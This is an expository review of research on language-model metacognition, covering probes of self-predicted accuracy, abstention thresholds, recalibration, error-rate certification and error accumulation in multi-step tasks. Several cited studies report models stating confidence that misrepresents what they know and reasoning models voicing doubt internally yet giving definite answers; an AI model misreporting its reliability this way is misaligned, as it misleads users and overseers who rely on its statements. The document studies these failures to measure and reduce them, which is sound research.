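Good results on new questions don't show what a trained predictor has learned. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) studied this in ten open models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering and without any reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, the medical test MedMCQA and a set of generated arithmetic problems, which made five datasets when versions with four and ten options were counted separately. The study kept whole subjects in each dataset for testing, including computer science, history and philosophy as the three from MMLU-Pro.

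The format made it possible to calculate accuracy exactly, as the probability that the model gives to the right option. For the second quantity, output consistency, the researchers measured how concentrated the probabilities are over all the options. With M options and H for the entropy of their probabilities,

consistency = 1 − H / log M

This consistency measure resembles the rescaled entropy that Lyu and colleagues computed from samples, but it uses the model's probabilities directly. It is 0 if four options have equal probabilities and 1 if one option has all the probability. If the probabilities are 97, 1, 1 and 1%, the entropy is 0.168 nats and log 4 is 1.386, so the consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386 = 0.88. The consistency is the same whether the favoured option is right or wrong, but accuracy is 0.97 if it is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

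Before training, each model stated its expected accuracy as a percentage. The correlation between these figures and the model's true accuracy was 0.04 on average, so they were practically useless. The researchers then added a linear probe to the end of the network and a small set of weights inside it, and trained both to predict accuracy. The correlation on the held-out subjects rose to 0.73, and it improved for every model and dataset. The increase somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the way of obtaining predictions also changed. The untrained models, some of them base models, had to produce a number from a plain-text prompt with no examples, while the trained ones only had to supply hidden states to a probe.

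On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the trained predictors' confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, by an average of 0.12 across the ten models. On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy, by an average of 0.27. For example, the confidence of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy on the medical questions, compared with 0.84 and 0.99 on arithmetic. On the medical questions, its confidence was high when the model nearly always chose the right option, but also for many questions on which the model nearly always chose the same wrong one.

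Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplications by a single digit, and the training set included harder multiplications and single-digit additions. Nothing in the training set was as similar to ophthalmology, one of the held-out medical subjects. When the researchers tested the arithmetic predictors on science and medicine, confidence again followed consistency. Across individual questions, confidence was closer to accuracy for those similar to the training data and closer to consistency for dissimilar ones. Confidence also became linked to consistency early in training and to accuracy later.

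The output probabilities are computed from the end of the network, so a probe placed there might just be measuring how concentrated they are. To check this, the researchers retrained everything with the probe in the middle of the network. The probe correlated less with accuracy (0.55), but confidence still tracked consistency to the same degree on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA. On arithmetic, its advantage in tracking accuracy almost disappeared.

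The training target was accuracy, but consistency is a good substitute when the answers a model gives consistently are usually right. If a model gives one option a probability of 97% on each of a set of questions, and that option is right for 80% of them, its average accuracy is about 0.78. A predictor that uses only how concentrated the probabilities are will minimize its squared error by predicting 0.78 for every question in the set, so it will miss the confidently repeated errors on the other 20%. More training questions of the same kind won't help, because the concentration of the probabilities doesn't distinguish these errors from the right answers.

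Yax and colleagues conclude that such errors may be undetectable "from the inside", which seems to conflict with the results of Tan and colleagues, whose probes could often distinguish them from right answers. But those probes read the hidden states after the model had answered, and the main comparison tested each dataset separately. Yax and colleagues' conclusion concerns unfamiliar subjects, and they find that confidence can follow accuracy on familiar material. The two studies are compatible if a probe learns which kinds of question a model gets wrong and can't apply what it learned when the subject changes.

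### Is it self-knowledge?

A model can learn which subjects it does badly in, but an outsider could learn this too. Researchers use the term "privileged access" for information about a model that only that model has. To test for it, they train the model and a second model on the same data about the first model's behaviour. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second does.

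Most direct comparisons find little difference between using a model to predict its own errors and using another model to predict them. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested five model families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and found no consistent advantage for models predicting their own correctness. Fine-tuning might have hidden such an advantage, so the study also tried predictors without training and again found no systematic advantage. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on another model's hidden states for the same questions. The two did equally well on mathematics and were comparable on factual questions for two of the three models. Even a probe on a separate embedding model, which only turns text into a list of numbers, did as well as a probe on the model's own states on mathematics and only slightly worse on factual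 questions.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about how their own behaviour would change under different conditions. Each model could predict its own behaviour only as well as the other model could predict it. The study concerns behaviour in general rather than correctness. It cites one earlier study that found privileged access in a related setting and one that did not.

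These results may underestimate self-knowledge, because the same questions are often hard for different models. *Masked by Consensus* presents its result on the full test sets as an initial finding and also counts how often the models differ in what they get right. Suppose two models each answer 70% of the questions correctly, and both get the same 20% wrong. Knowing only which questions the second model got right would predict the first model's successes with an AUROC of 0.76, a typical value for published confidence signals. Any private knowledge the first model had of its own errors could show only on the 20% of questions that exactly one of the models answers correctly.

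Kadavath and colleagues looked at questions of this kind and found that each model's forecasts were only slightly higher for the questions that it alone got right. The Gnosis results are similar. A version trained on Qwen3 1.7B judged the mathematics answers of the 4-billion-parameter Thinking model with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the version trained on the Thinking model itself. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.81 and 0.82. Some of the information these predictors use may well be specific to one model, but most of it seems to be the general difficulty of the question and signs of error in the answer that related models share.

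Yax and colleagues distinguish two kinds of metacognition. They call the prediction of accuracy on familiar subjects third-person, comparing it to what an outside observer could learn from a model's record. They call the link with consistency first-person, because it reflects the model's own state, namely how firmly it favours one option. The distinction is plausible, but they did not train a second model to predict the first one's consistency, so they haven't shown that this information is private to the model.

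### Having the information and using it

A successful probe shows that information about errors can be extracted from the hidden states, but not that the model uses this information when it answers or states its confidence. A more complex probe may compute more of the prediction itself, which is why *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* uses a purely linear one. Gnosis, which has 5 million parameters, could be combining scattered pieces of information that the language model itself never combines.

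There is good evidence that a model's stated confidence leaves out information the model has about its errors. In two experiments, output probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did. Damani and colleagues tested a model trained with the usual reward on HotpotQA and found an AUROC of 0.50, exactly chance, for its stated confidence and 0.72 for the probability of its answers. Hedna and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and measured 0.51 for stated confidence and 0.69 for normalized P(True).

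Training can at least partly close this gap. With the Brier reward, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA, so a model can learn to put such information into words. This result doesn't show whether the model already used the information before training or learned a new way to judge answers. Yax and colleagues' predictors have the same limitation, because training changed the networks so much that they could no longer answer the questions. One could test directly whether a model uses the information by shifting its hidden states in the direction a probe associates with errors, then checking whether its stated confidence falls or it starts to decline questions. Gnosis can't provide this evidence because it observes the model without altering it.

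## Using a signal to decide when to abstain

### Coverage and risk

Selective prediction means answering a question only when a confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstaining or passing the question to a person or a stronger model. Any self-monitoring signal can supply the score. With s for the score and τ for the threshold, a system gives its answer when s ≥ τ. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

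coverage(τ) = (answers with s ≥ τ) / (all questions)

risk(τ) = (wrong answers with s ≥ τ) / (answers with s ≥ τ)

Raising the threshold never increases coverage, and it usually, but not always, lowers the risk. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and its answers, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong.

| Answers kept | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
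|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Risk | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 40% |

Plotting the risk against the coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. If a user tolerates a risk of up to 20%, the best threshold here keeps six answers. Shen proves that, in general, the lowest threshold that meets the limit gives the most coverage. This holds even if some higher threshold breaks the limit, as the one that keeps four answers does here.

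The risk stays near the overall error rate at every level of coverage if the signal is uninformative. With a perfect signal, the risk is zero until coverage exceeds the model's accuracy. In the earlier example of two models with the same accuracy, Model A can only answer every question, at a risk of 30%, while Model B can also answer only the 600 questions it is more confident about, at a risk of 10%.

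### Setting the threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. Someone who would rather have no answer than one with three-to-one odds of being right should therefore use a threshold above 0.75.

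This rule requires calibrated confidence. With a penalty of 3, Model B's stated confidence of 95% or 85% is above the threshold on every question, so it would answer all of them and score 700 − 3 × 300 = −200 points, which is worse than abstaining on every question. If the two confidence levels are first relabelled as 90% and 40%, to match B's record, B answers only the first 600 questions and scores 540 − 3 × 60 = 360. An alternative is to skip the relabelling and pick the threshold that scores best on questions with known answers. Calibration then matters less, but the threshold can no longer be read as a probability of being correct, and a change in the penalty requires a new search.

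### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration uses a set of questions with known answers to correct each confidence value c. Two of the standard methods work on the log-odds, log(c / (1 − c)), which are zero at c = 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T:

new log-odds = old log-odds / T

A T above 1 moves every confidence value towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves every value away from it. The method fits only one number, so it needs little data but can't make complicated corrections. For Model B, T = 1.34 lowers 95% confidence to 90%, which matches the share of those answers that are right. But it lowers 85% confidence only to 78%, even though just 40% of those answers are right.

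Platt scaling also shifts the log-odds up or down:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

For Model B, a = 2.15 and b = −4.14 turn a confidence of 95% into 90% and 85% into 40%, as required. The fit is exact only because Model B uses just two confidence values.

Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never decreases as the original confidence rises, without assuming a formula. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of answers at 70, 80, 90 and 100% confidence, and the shares of right answers are 50, 65, 60 and 90%. The share falls from 65 to 60% as confidence rises from 80 to 90%, so the method merges those two groups and gives both their average. The new values are 50, 62.5, 62.5 and 90%. The method can fit any rising pattern, but merging groups creates ties, and no threshold can separate tied answers. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression reduced the number of different confidence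 values from an average of 20.2 to 5.3. Because of this loss, and because the two methods had about equally low calibration error, Shen chose Platt scaling for deciding when to abstain.

Recalibration has to suit the particular model. Shen compared temperatures on the 14 combinations of model and test where temperature scaling could work. The average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature for all of them, 0.155 with one for each test, and 0.072 with one for each combination.

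### Why recalibration can't improve the ranking

A strictly increasing recalibration keeps confidence values in the same order, so it does not change the risk–coverage curve. Temperature scaling is one example, and Platt scaling is another when a is positive.

To see why, call the recalibration g and take any threshold τ on the old scale. An answer with confidence c ≥ τ has g(c) ≥ g(τ), and an answer with c < τ has g(c) < g(τ). The threshold g(τ) on the new scale therefore keeps the same answers, with the same coverage and risk. Conversely, any threshold on the new scale keeps the same answers as an old-scale threshold set to the old confidence of the least confident answer kept. So every point on one curve is also on the other.

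The AUROC doesn't change either. It depends only on whether the right answer in each pair of a right and a wrong answer has higher, lower or equal confidence. A strictly increasing function preserves that order, including ties.

The proof requires that the new value depend only on the old one. This condition fails when one applies a temperature to the probabilities of several options and uses the largest as the confidence. Suppose one question has four options with probabilities of 50, 50, 0 and 0%, and another has four with 46, 18, 18 and 18%. At T = 0.5, the largest probability stays at 50% for the first question but rises to 69% for the second, which reverses the order of the two questions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, recalibrate four-option probabilities with a temperature and state that the AUROC can't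 change. Their claim is strictly true only with two options, although the differences may be small in practice.

Temperature scaling has a second limit. Suppose a model always states a confidence above 50% but is right less than half the time. Its log-odds are all positive, and dividing a positive number by T leaves it positive, so every recalibrated value is still above 50%. The average confidence is then above 50% too, while the accuracy is below it. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between these two averages, because it adds up the sizes of the gaps in all the bins without letting positive and negative ones cancel. Therefore

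ECE > 0.5 − accuracy

for every possible T. At an accuracy of 30%, no temperature can bring the ECE below 0.20.

In Shen's study, eight of the 22 combinations of model and test ended up close to this limit. For Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262. Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030, because its offset b can shift the log-odds below zero. The ranking stayed close to chance, so a user can learn from the recalibrated confidence that about a quarter of the model's answers are right, but not which ones.

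### Certifying an error rate

A threshold that gave few errors on 200 test questions may have done so by luck. The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for this. If k of the n answers above a threshold are wrong, the bound is the true error rate r at which seeing k errors or fewer would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σⱼ C(n, j) × rʲ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed from j = 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n, and δ = 0.05 gives 95% confidence. With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − r)ⁿ. If the true error rate were 10%, the probability of seeing no errors would be 0.9²⁸ = 0.052 among 28 answers and 0.9²⁹ = 0.047 among 29. Certifying a risk of at most 10% at 95% confidence therefore takes at least 29 retained answers if none is wrong, and 46 if one is.

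These numbers hold for a single threshold chosen in advance. Someone who tries twenty thresholds and picks one that passes has twenty chances to pass by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, so each must pass at 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which keeps the total chance of a false pass at or below 5%. Certification without any errors then takes 57 answers, since 0.9⁵⁷ is just below 0.0025. When some answers are wrong, the correction adds more to the number required. If 8 of 150 retained answers are wrong, the observed risk is only 5.3%, and at a true risk of 10% the chance of so few errors is about 3%. That meets the 5% limit for one threshold chosen in advance but not the 0.25% limit for each of twenty. Few of the small models that Shen tested could pass with 200 calibration questions.

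Shen used the same 200 questions to fit the Platt scaling and to choose the threshold. This is legitimate because a strictly increasing recalibration doesn't change which answers a threshold can keep. The same reasoning doesn't apply to isotonic regression, because the known answers determine which confidence values it merges.

The certificate limits only the average error rate over all the answers the system gives, so individual answers can still be wrong, and one subject could have a much higher error rate than the rest. It also assumes that later questions are independent draws from the same source as the calibration questions. A certificate based on last year's customer questions doesn't guarantee an error rate for questions about a new product.

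### When the questions change

Shen tested what happens when this assumption fails. He chose thresholds on ARC-Challenge, the grade-school science test, to keep risk at or below 20%, then used them unchanged on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. The thresholds had no certificate. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The table compares each model's error rate on answers that scored above the threshold with its error rate on all TruthfulQA questions.

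| Model | Coverage | Error rate above threshold | Error rate on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 49.3% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 32.9% |

For four of the five models, the thresholds allowed nearly every answer. The models were accurate enough on the science questions to answer almost all of them, and they stated about the same confidence on TruthfulQA while making many more mistakes. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters withheld most of its answers, but half of those it gave were wrong.

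Fitting a separate temperature for each test helped only the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which came within 0.9 points of the limit, though its coverage fell to 34.8%. The 4-billion-parameter version no longer answered anything, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama still had an error rate near 50% because its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The fitting also required labelled questions from TruthfulQA, which someone facing an unexpected change of subject won't have.

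TruthfulQA is a severe test because its wrong options are chosen to mislead, and a milder change would probably do less damage. Still, the result agrees with that of Kadavath and colleagues, whose trained forecaster gave scores with useless numerical values on some new tasks but kept some of its ability to rank. A threshold depends on the numerical values, so it is more fragile than the ranking. The safest response is to label a few dozen answers from the new subject and certify the threshold again.

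### Tests that reward guessing

A model can also abstain by itself, by replying "I don't know", and its training influences how often it does so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Accuracy scoring is the case t = 0 in the formula above, with no penalty for errors, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. They argue that developers who select and tune models by their test scores therefore select for guessing. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains factual errors.

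*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version of the argument published in *Nature* in 2026, adds a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when told always to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |

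When the models could abstain, o4-mini had higher overall accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but only because GPT-5-mini guessed less. When the instructions told both always to answer, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead. GPT-5-mini had also abstained mostly on questions it was likely to get wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it answered when it could abstain, but on only about one in eleven of the additional questions it answered under the new instructions, which raised its overall accuracy by 5.8 points.

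Kalai and colleagues don't propose yet another test of hallucination. They want existing tests to penalize errors and to state the penalty in each question, as some school examinations do. A model could then be cautious at t = 0.9 and guess freely at t = 0. They call this ability behavioural calibration, and one can measure it without asking for a confidence figure, by comparing right and wrong answers across several values of t. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

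The *Nature* study tested how scoring affects a simple safeguard. A model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. This is a minimal form of the agreement signal. The table gives the average score per question without and with the check, under ordinary accuracy scoring and under scoring with a penalty of 1 that the prompt didn't mention.

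| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, with check | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it, but it improved all four models' scores when errors were penalized.

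When the prompt explained the scoring, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.46. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. If a model estimated its chances correctly and followed the rule, every answer it gave would have a positive expected score. The study attributes the negative scores to overconfidence, but a model that estimated its chances correctly and then failed to apply the threshold would produce them too.

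The argument about scoring is hard to dispute, but it identifies an incentive without measuring its effect on training. How much of the guessing in current models comes from tests is therefore less certain. Damani and colleagues' model was overconfident after training with the usual reward, which works like accuracy scoring, and this is some evidence of such an effect. The *Nature* study also concedes that people seldom state a penalty when they ask a question, so a model that behaves well under explicit rules might still guess too much in ordinary use.

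### Do models act on their confidence?

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use their own confidence when they may abstain. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option questions and first had GPT-4o, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, DeepSeek with 671 billion and Qwen with 80 billion answer all of them. They recorded the probability of the chosen option and, in a separate request, a stated confidence. They then repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. A logistic formula described each model's decisions:

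P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

Here σ turns log-odds into a probability, and difficulty is GPT-4o's accuracy on the question over twenty runs with the options in different orders. The model's implicit threshold is the confidence at which the formula gives a 50% chance of abstaining. Confidence had about ten times as much influence on abstention as alternatives such as the question's topic and wording. Stated confidence helped predict abstention even when the formula included the option's probability, although it was worse than that probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models also adjusted when the prompt told them to abstain below a given level of confidence.

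These correlations don't prove that confidence causes abstention, so the researchers changed Gemma's hidden states while it answered. They took 25 questions on which its best option was far ahead of the abstention option and 25 on which the two were close, and subtracted the second group's average hidden state from the first's. Adding this difference while the model processed new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. This tests causation directly, which a probe alone can't do. However, the two groups of questions differed in the probability of abstaining as well as in confidence, so the shift may partly act directly on the tendency to abstain rather than through confidence. Based on a statistical analysis, the researchers attribute most of the effect to probability moving between the abstention option and the real answers, but this doesn't fully separate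 the two explanations.

Not every model abstains often when allowed to. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

A model can follow its confidence and still make poor decisions. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested this with a game in which a model either answers a question itself or delegates it to a teammate, and the team scores a point for each right answer. The prompt includes a record of earlier questions from which the model can estimate the teammate's accuracy. The model does best by answering whenever its own chance of being right exceeds that accuracy. If both are right 60% of the time, delegating at random gives a team score of 60%, but a model that could predict exactly which questions it would get right could answer those and delegate the rest, for a score of 0.6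 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%.

Ackerman tested 17 models on four sets of questions, where each model could answer a question or delegate it to a teammate. He compared these choices with whether the model had answered the same questions correctly beforehand. After he allowed for visible signs of difficulty, such as the subject and length of the question, the correlation never exceeded 0.3. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than either member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most teams scored well below their better member, so they would have scored higher if that member had answered every question.

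This doesn't necessarily contradict the strong influence of confidence that Kumaran and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. Ackerman mainly compares decisions with correctness, and a model can't reliably delegate the questions it would get wrong if its confidence doesn't identify them. In the models that reveal token probabilities, those probabilities predicted correctness with AUROCs of only 0.5 to 0.75. When Ackerman instead compared decisions with how widely a model's probability was spread over the options, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Weak signals therefore explain only part of the poor performance.

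Habits from training seem to explain some of the rest. OpenAI's models were nearly always biased towards answering, and some models hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. In an interim report on the same game, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too often. A similar pattern appeared when the models had no teammate and could pass instead, so the bias probably doesn't come from misjudging the teammate. Models also relied on misleading cues. For example, several delegated more often when a factual question asked for a number, although they did better than average on such questions.

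A model should also abstain when a question has no answer or cannot be answered from the information supplied. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 such questions in 20 datasets for *AbstentionBench*. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the dog's weight is not stated. They tested 20 models, mostly from 2024, and measured how often each one abstained when it should. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and allowing them more reasoning generally reduced abstention further. A small language model graded the replies and agreed with human judgements 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

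In several cases the reasoning models expressed doubt in their thinking traces and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same failure, in which reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but don't explicitly abstain when it can't. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one model through successive stages of training and found that the last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention. This result supports the argument about scoring more directly than the benchmark survey does. A carefully written system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) made models abstain more often, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improves the models' reasoning about uncertainty. Claude Fable 5.1's very low rate of invented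 answers in Signal65's test suggests that newer models may have improved.

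## From single questions to multi-step tasks

### How errors add up

Suppose a task takes twenty steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so one attempt in three contains an error. In general, t steps with accuracy p all succeed with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the number of steps H at which the success rate has fallen to s:

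H = ln s / ln p

For a 50% success rate, this gives about 34 steps at 98% per-step accuracy and 69 steps at 99%. Halving the error rate per step therefore doubles the length of task that a model can complete half the time.

The formula assumes that all steps are equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. None of this holds for real tasks. Suppose the model never fails a step in nine tasks out of ten, but gets each step of the tenth right only 80% of the time. Average step accuracy is still 98%, but the model now completes about 90% of twenty-step tasks, because its errors cluster in the few hard ones.

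Reliability can also fall as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each word a whole number, and on every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn, except the two smallest, which have 4 billion parameters each. But even the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

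To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier replies in the conversation so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. These errors affected larger models no less than smaller ones, but they didn't affect models that reasoned before each answer. Dependence on earlier errors makes recovery less likely and can turn one mistake into several. It doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because such a run has no earlier errors.

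Some steps also matter more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that tokens are not equally risky and groups them by how much they depend on distant parts of the text. It cites a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on those distant parts. If most of the risk lies in a few decisive tokens, a long answer need not be much riskier than a short one.

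### Confidence in a step, in the work so far and in the result

For a single question, one confidence figure is enough. A task with several steps has at least three: the chance that the latest step is right, the chance that all the work so far is right, and the chance that the final result will be right. If cᵢ is the chance that step i is right given that the earlier steps were, the confidence in the work after k steps should be

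gₖ = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ

Halfway through the twenty-step task, a model that cannot check its steps should be 98% confident in its latest step, 82% in the work so far and 67% in the final result. Its confidence in the work so far should fall with every step, while its confidence in the final result should stay at 67% throughout. If the model could verify that the first ten steps were right, its confidence in the final result should rise to 82%. A model that sometimes corrects its mistakes can reasonably be more confident in the final result than in the work so far.

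Someone deciding whether to start a task needs a forecast of the result, but someone deciding whether to stop and go back needs an estimate of confidence in the work so far that falls when something goes wrong.

### Stated confidence at the first error

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) tested whether it does. He had four models, none using a separate reasoning mode, solve problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. After every step, the models wrote one percentage for their confidence in that step alone and another for their confidence that everything so far was right. With eight attempts per problem, there were 15,200 in total.

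Theron then kept the problems that a model solved on 15 to 85% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 read these attempts and looked for the first wrong step. It had the correct solution but not the confidence figures. When tested on solutions with known errors, it found the exact step in 85 of 100, and it found no error in 97 of 100 correct solutions. In the experiment, it located 2,017 first errors.

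| Model | First errors | Confidence in the step | Confidence in the work so far | Drops of 10 points or more | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 489 | 95.3% | 95.1% | 1.6% | 0.537 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 701 | 97.6% | 97.2% | 8.7% | 0.561 |
| Mistral, 7B | 761 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4, 14.7B | 66 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0% | 0.500 |

The models' confidence in their work so far hardly changed when they made their first error. Llama's confidence dropped from the previous step most often, but it did so at only 8.7% of first errors and at 4.1% of comparable steps in flawless attempts. About 63% of Mistral's attempts at these problems contained an error, but its confidence in the work so far still averaged 99.2% at the first error.

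The AUROC measures how well confidence in the work so far separates sound work from work that already contains an error. Theron calculated it by comparing only steps with the same number, because later steps are more likely to follow an error. Using the step number alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, higher than any of the models' confidence figures.

The models also failed to combine their confidence over several steps. Qwen typically reported about 95% confidence both in the latest step and in all the work so far, although four steps at 95% each would justify only 81% for the whole. At the first error, its confidence in the work so far was on average 9 percentage points higher than the product of its confidences in the individual steps.

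This is a hard test because it leaves out problems that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. If those were included, a signal could predict failure somewhat better just by separating the easy problems from the hard ones. Phi-4's result rests on only 25 problems, but when a model gives almost the same figure at every step, more problems of the same kind are unlikely to change the result much.

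### Noticing an error and repairing it

A model that fails to lower its confidence after a mistake might still be able to correct the mistake. Theron tested this ability separately by changing the confidence figures himself. He cut off an attempt just after its first wrong step, set both percentages to either 95 or 10, and let the model continue eight times. He did the same with correct work. In a second version, he also instructed the model in the prompt to re-examine its steps whenever its confidence in the work fell below 50%. The table shows how many continuations reached the right answer.

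| Model | After an error: 95% | After an error: 10% | After an error: 10% and instruction | After correct work: 95% | After correct work: 10% | After correct work: 10% and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 38.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 32.5% | 81.8% | 68.8% | 53.4% |
| Mistral, 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% | 58.3% |
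| Phi-4, 14.7B | 2.0% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% | 81.2% |

A low confidence score after an error raised the success rate in all four models, even though the score did not identify the error. A low score also hurt performance when the work was correct. The models therefore respond to doubt whether or not it is justified. When instructed to re-examine, Llama showed signs of backtracking in 92% of its continuations, both after errors and after correct work.

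Whether to insert doubt depends on how often it lands on a real error. If π is the share of warnings that are correct, the change in accuracy is

π × gain after an error − (1 − π) × loss after correct work

and this is positive when π is greater than loss / (gain + loss). For Llama without the instruction, the gain is 10.2 points and the loss 13.0, so at least 56% of the warnings must be correct. The corresponding threshold is 36% for Qwen, 67% for Mistral and 45% for Phi-4.

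The models' own drops in confidence don't seem good enough for this. Before the last step, Llama's confidence fell by ten points or more at 44 first errors and at 44 steps in flawless attempts. Acting on these drops would therefore be right at most half the time, below Llama's threshold of 56%. For Qwen, the counts were 6 and 19. False alarms also add up over a task. Theron calculates that if the first error comes at the sixth step, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps will interrupt about 23% of attempts before they reach it.

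Theron concludes that the main obstacle to self-correction is noticing the error. This fits an earlier study he cites, by Tyen and colleagues, in which models could often correct an error once told where it was. But repair was also unreliable. Even when the wrong step was followed by an explicit statement that it contained an error, no model reached the right answer in more than 43% of its continuations.

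Theron tested only the percentages the models wrote while they were still solving the problem. He did not look at token probabilities or ask a model to judge the same steps in a fresh prompt. Probabilities and probes often separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, so the models may have had information about their errors that their written percentages didn't reflect.

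### Reasoning switched on and off

Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in their training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Qwen3 models avoid this problem because they can answer with or without a long reasoning trace using the same parameters. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions both ways, with eight samples for each of 1,171 problems. The study also ran four other models for comparison, for a total of 74,944 samples.

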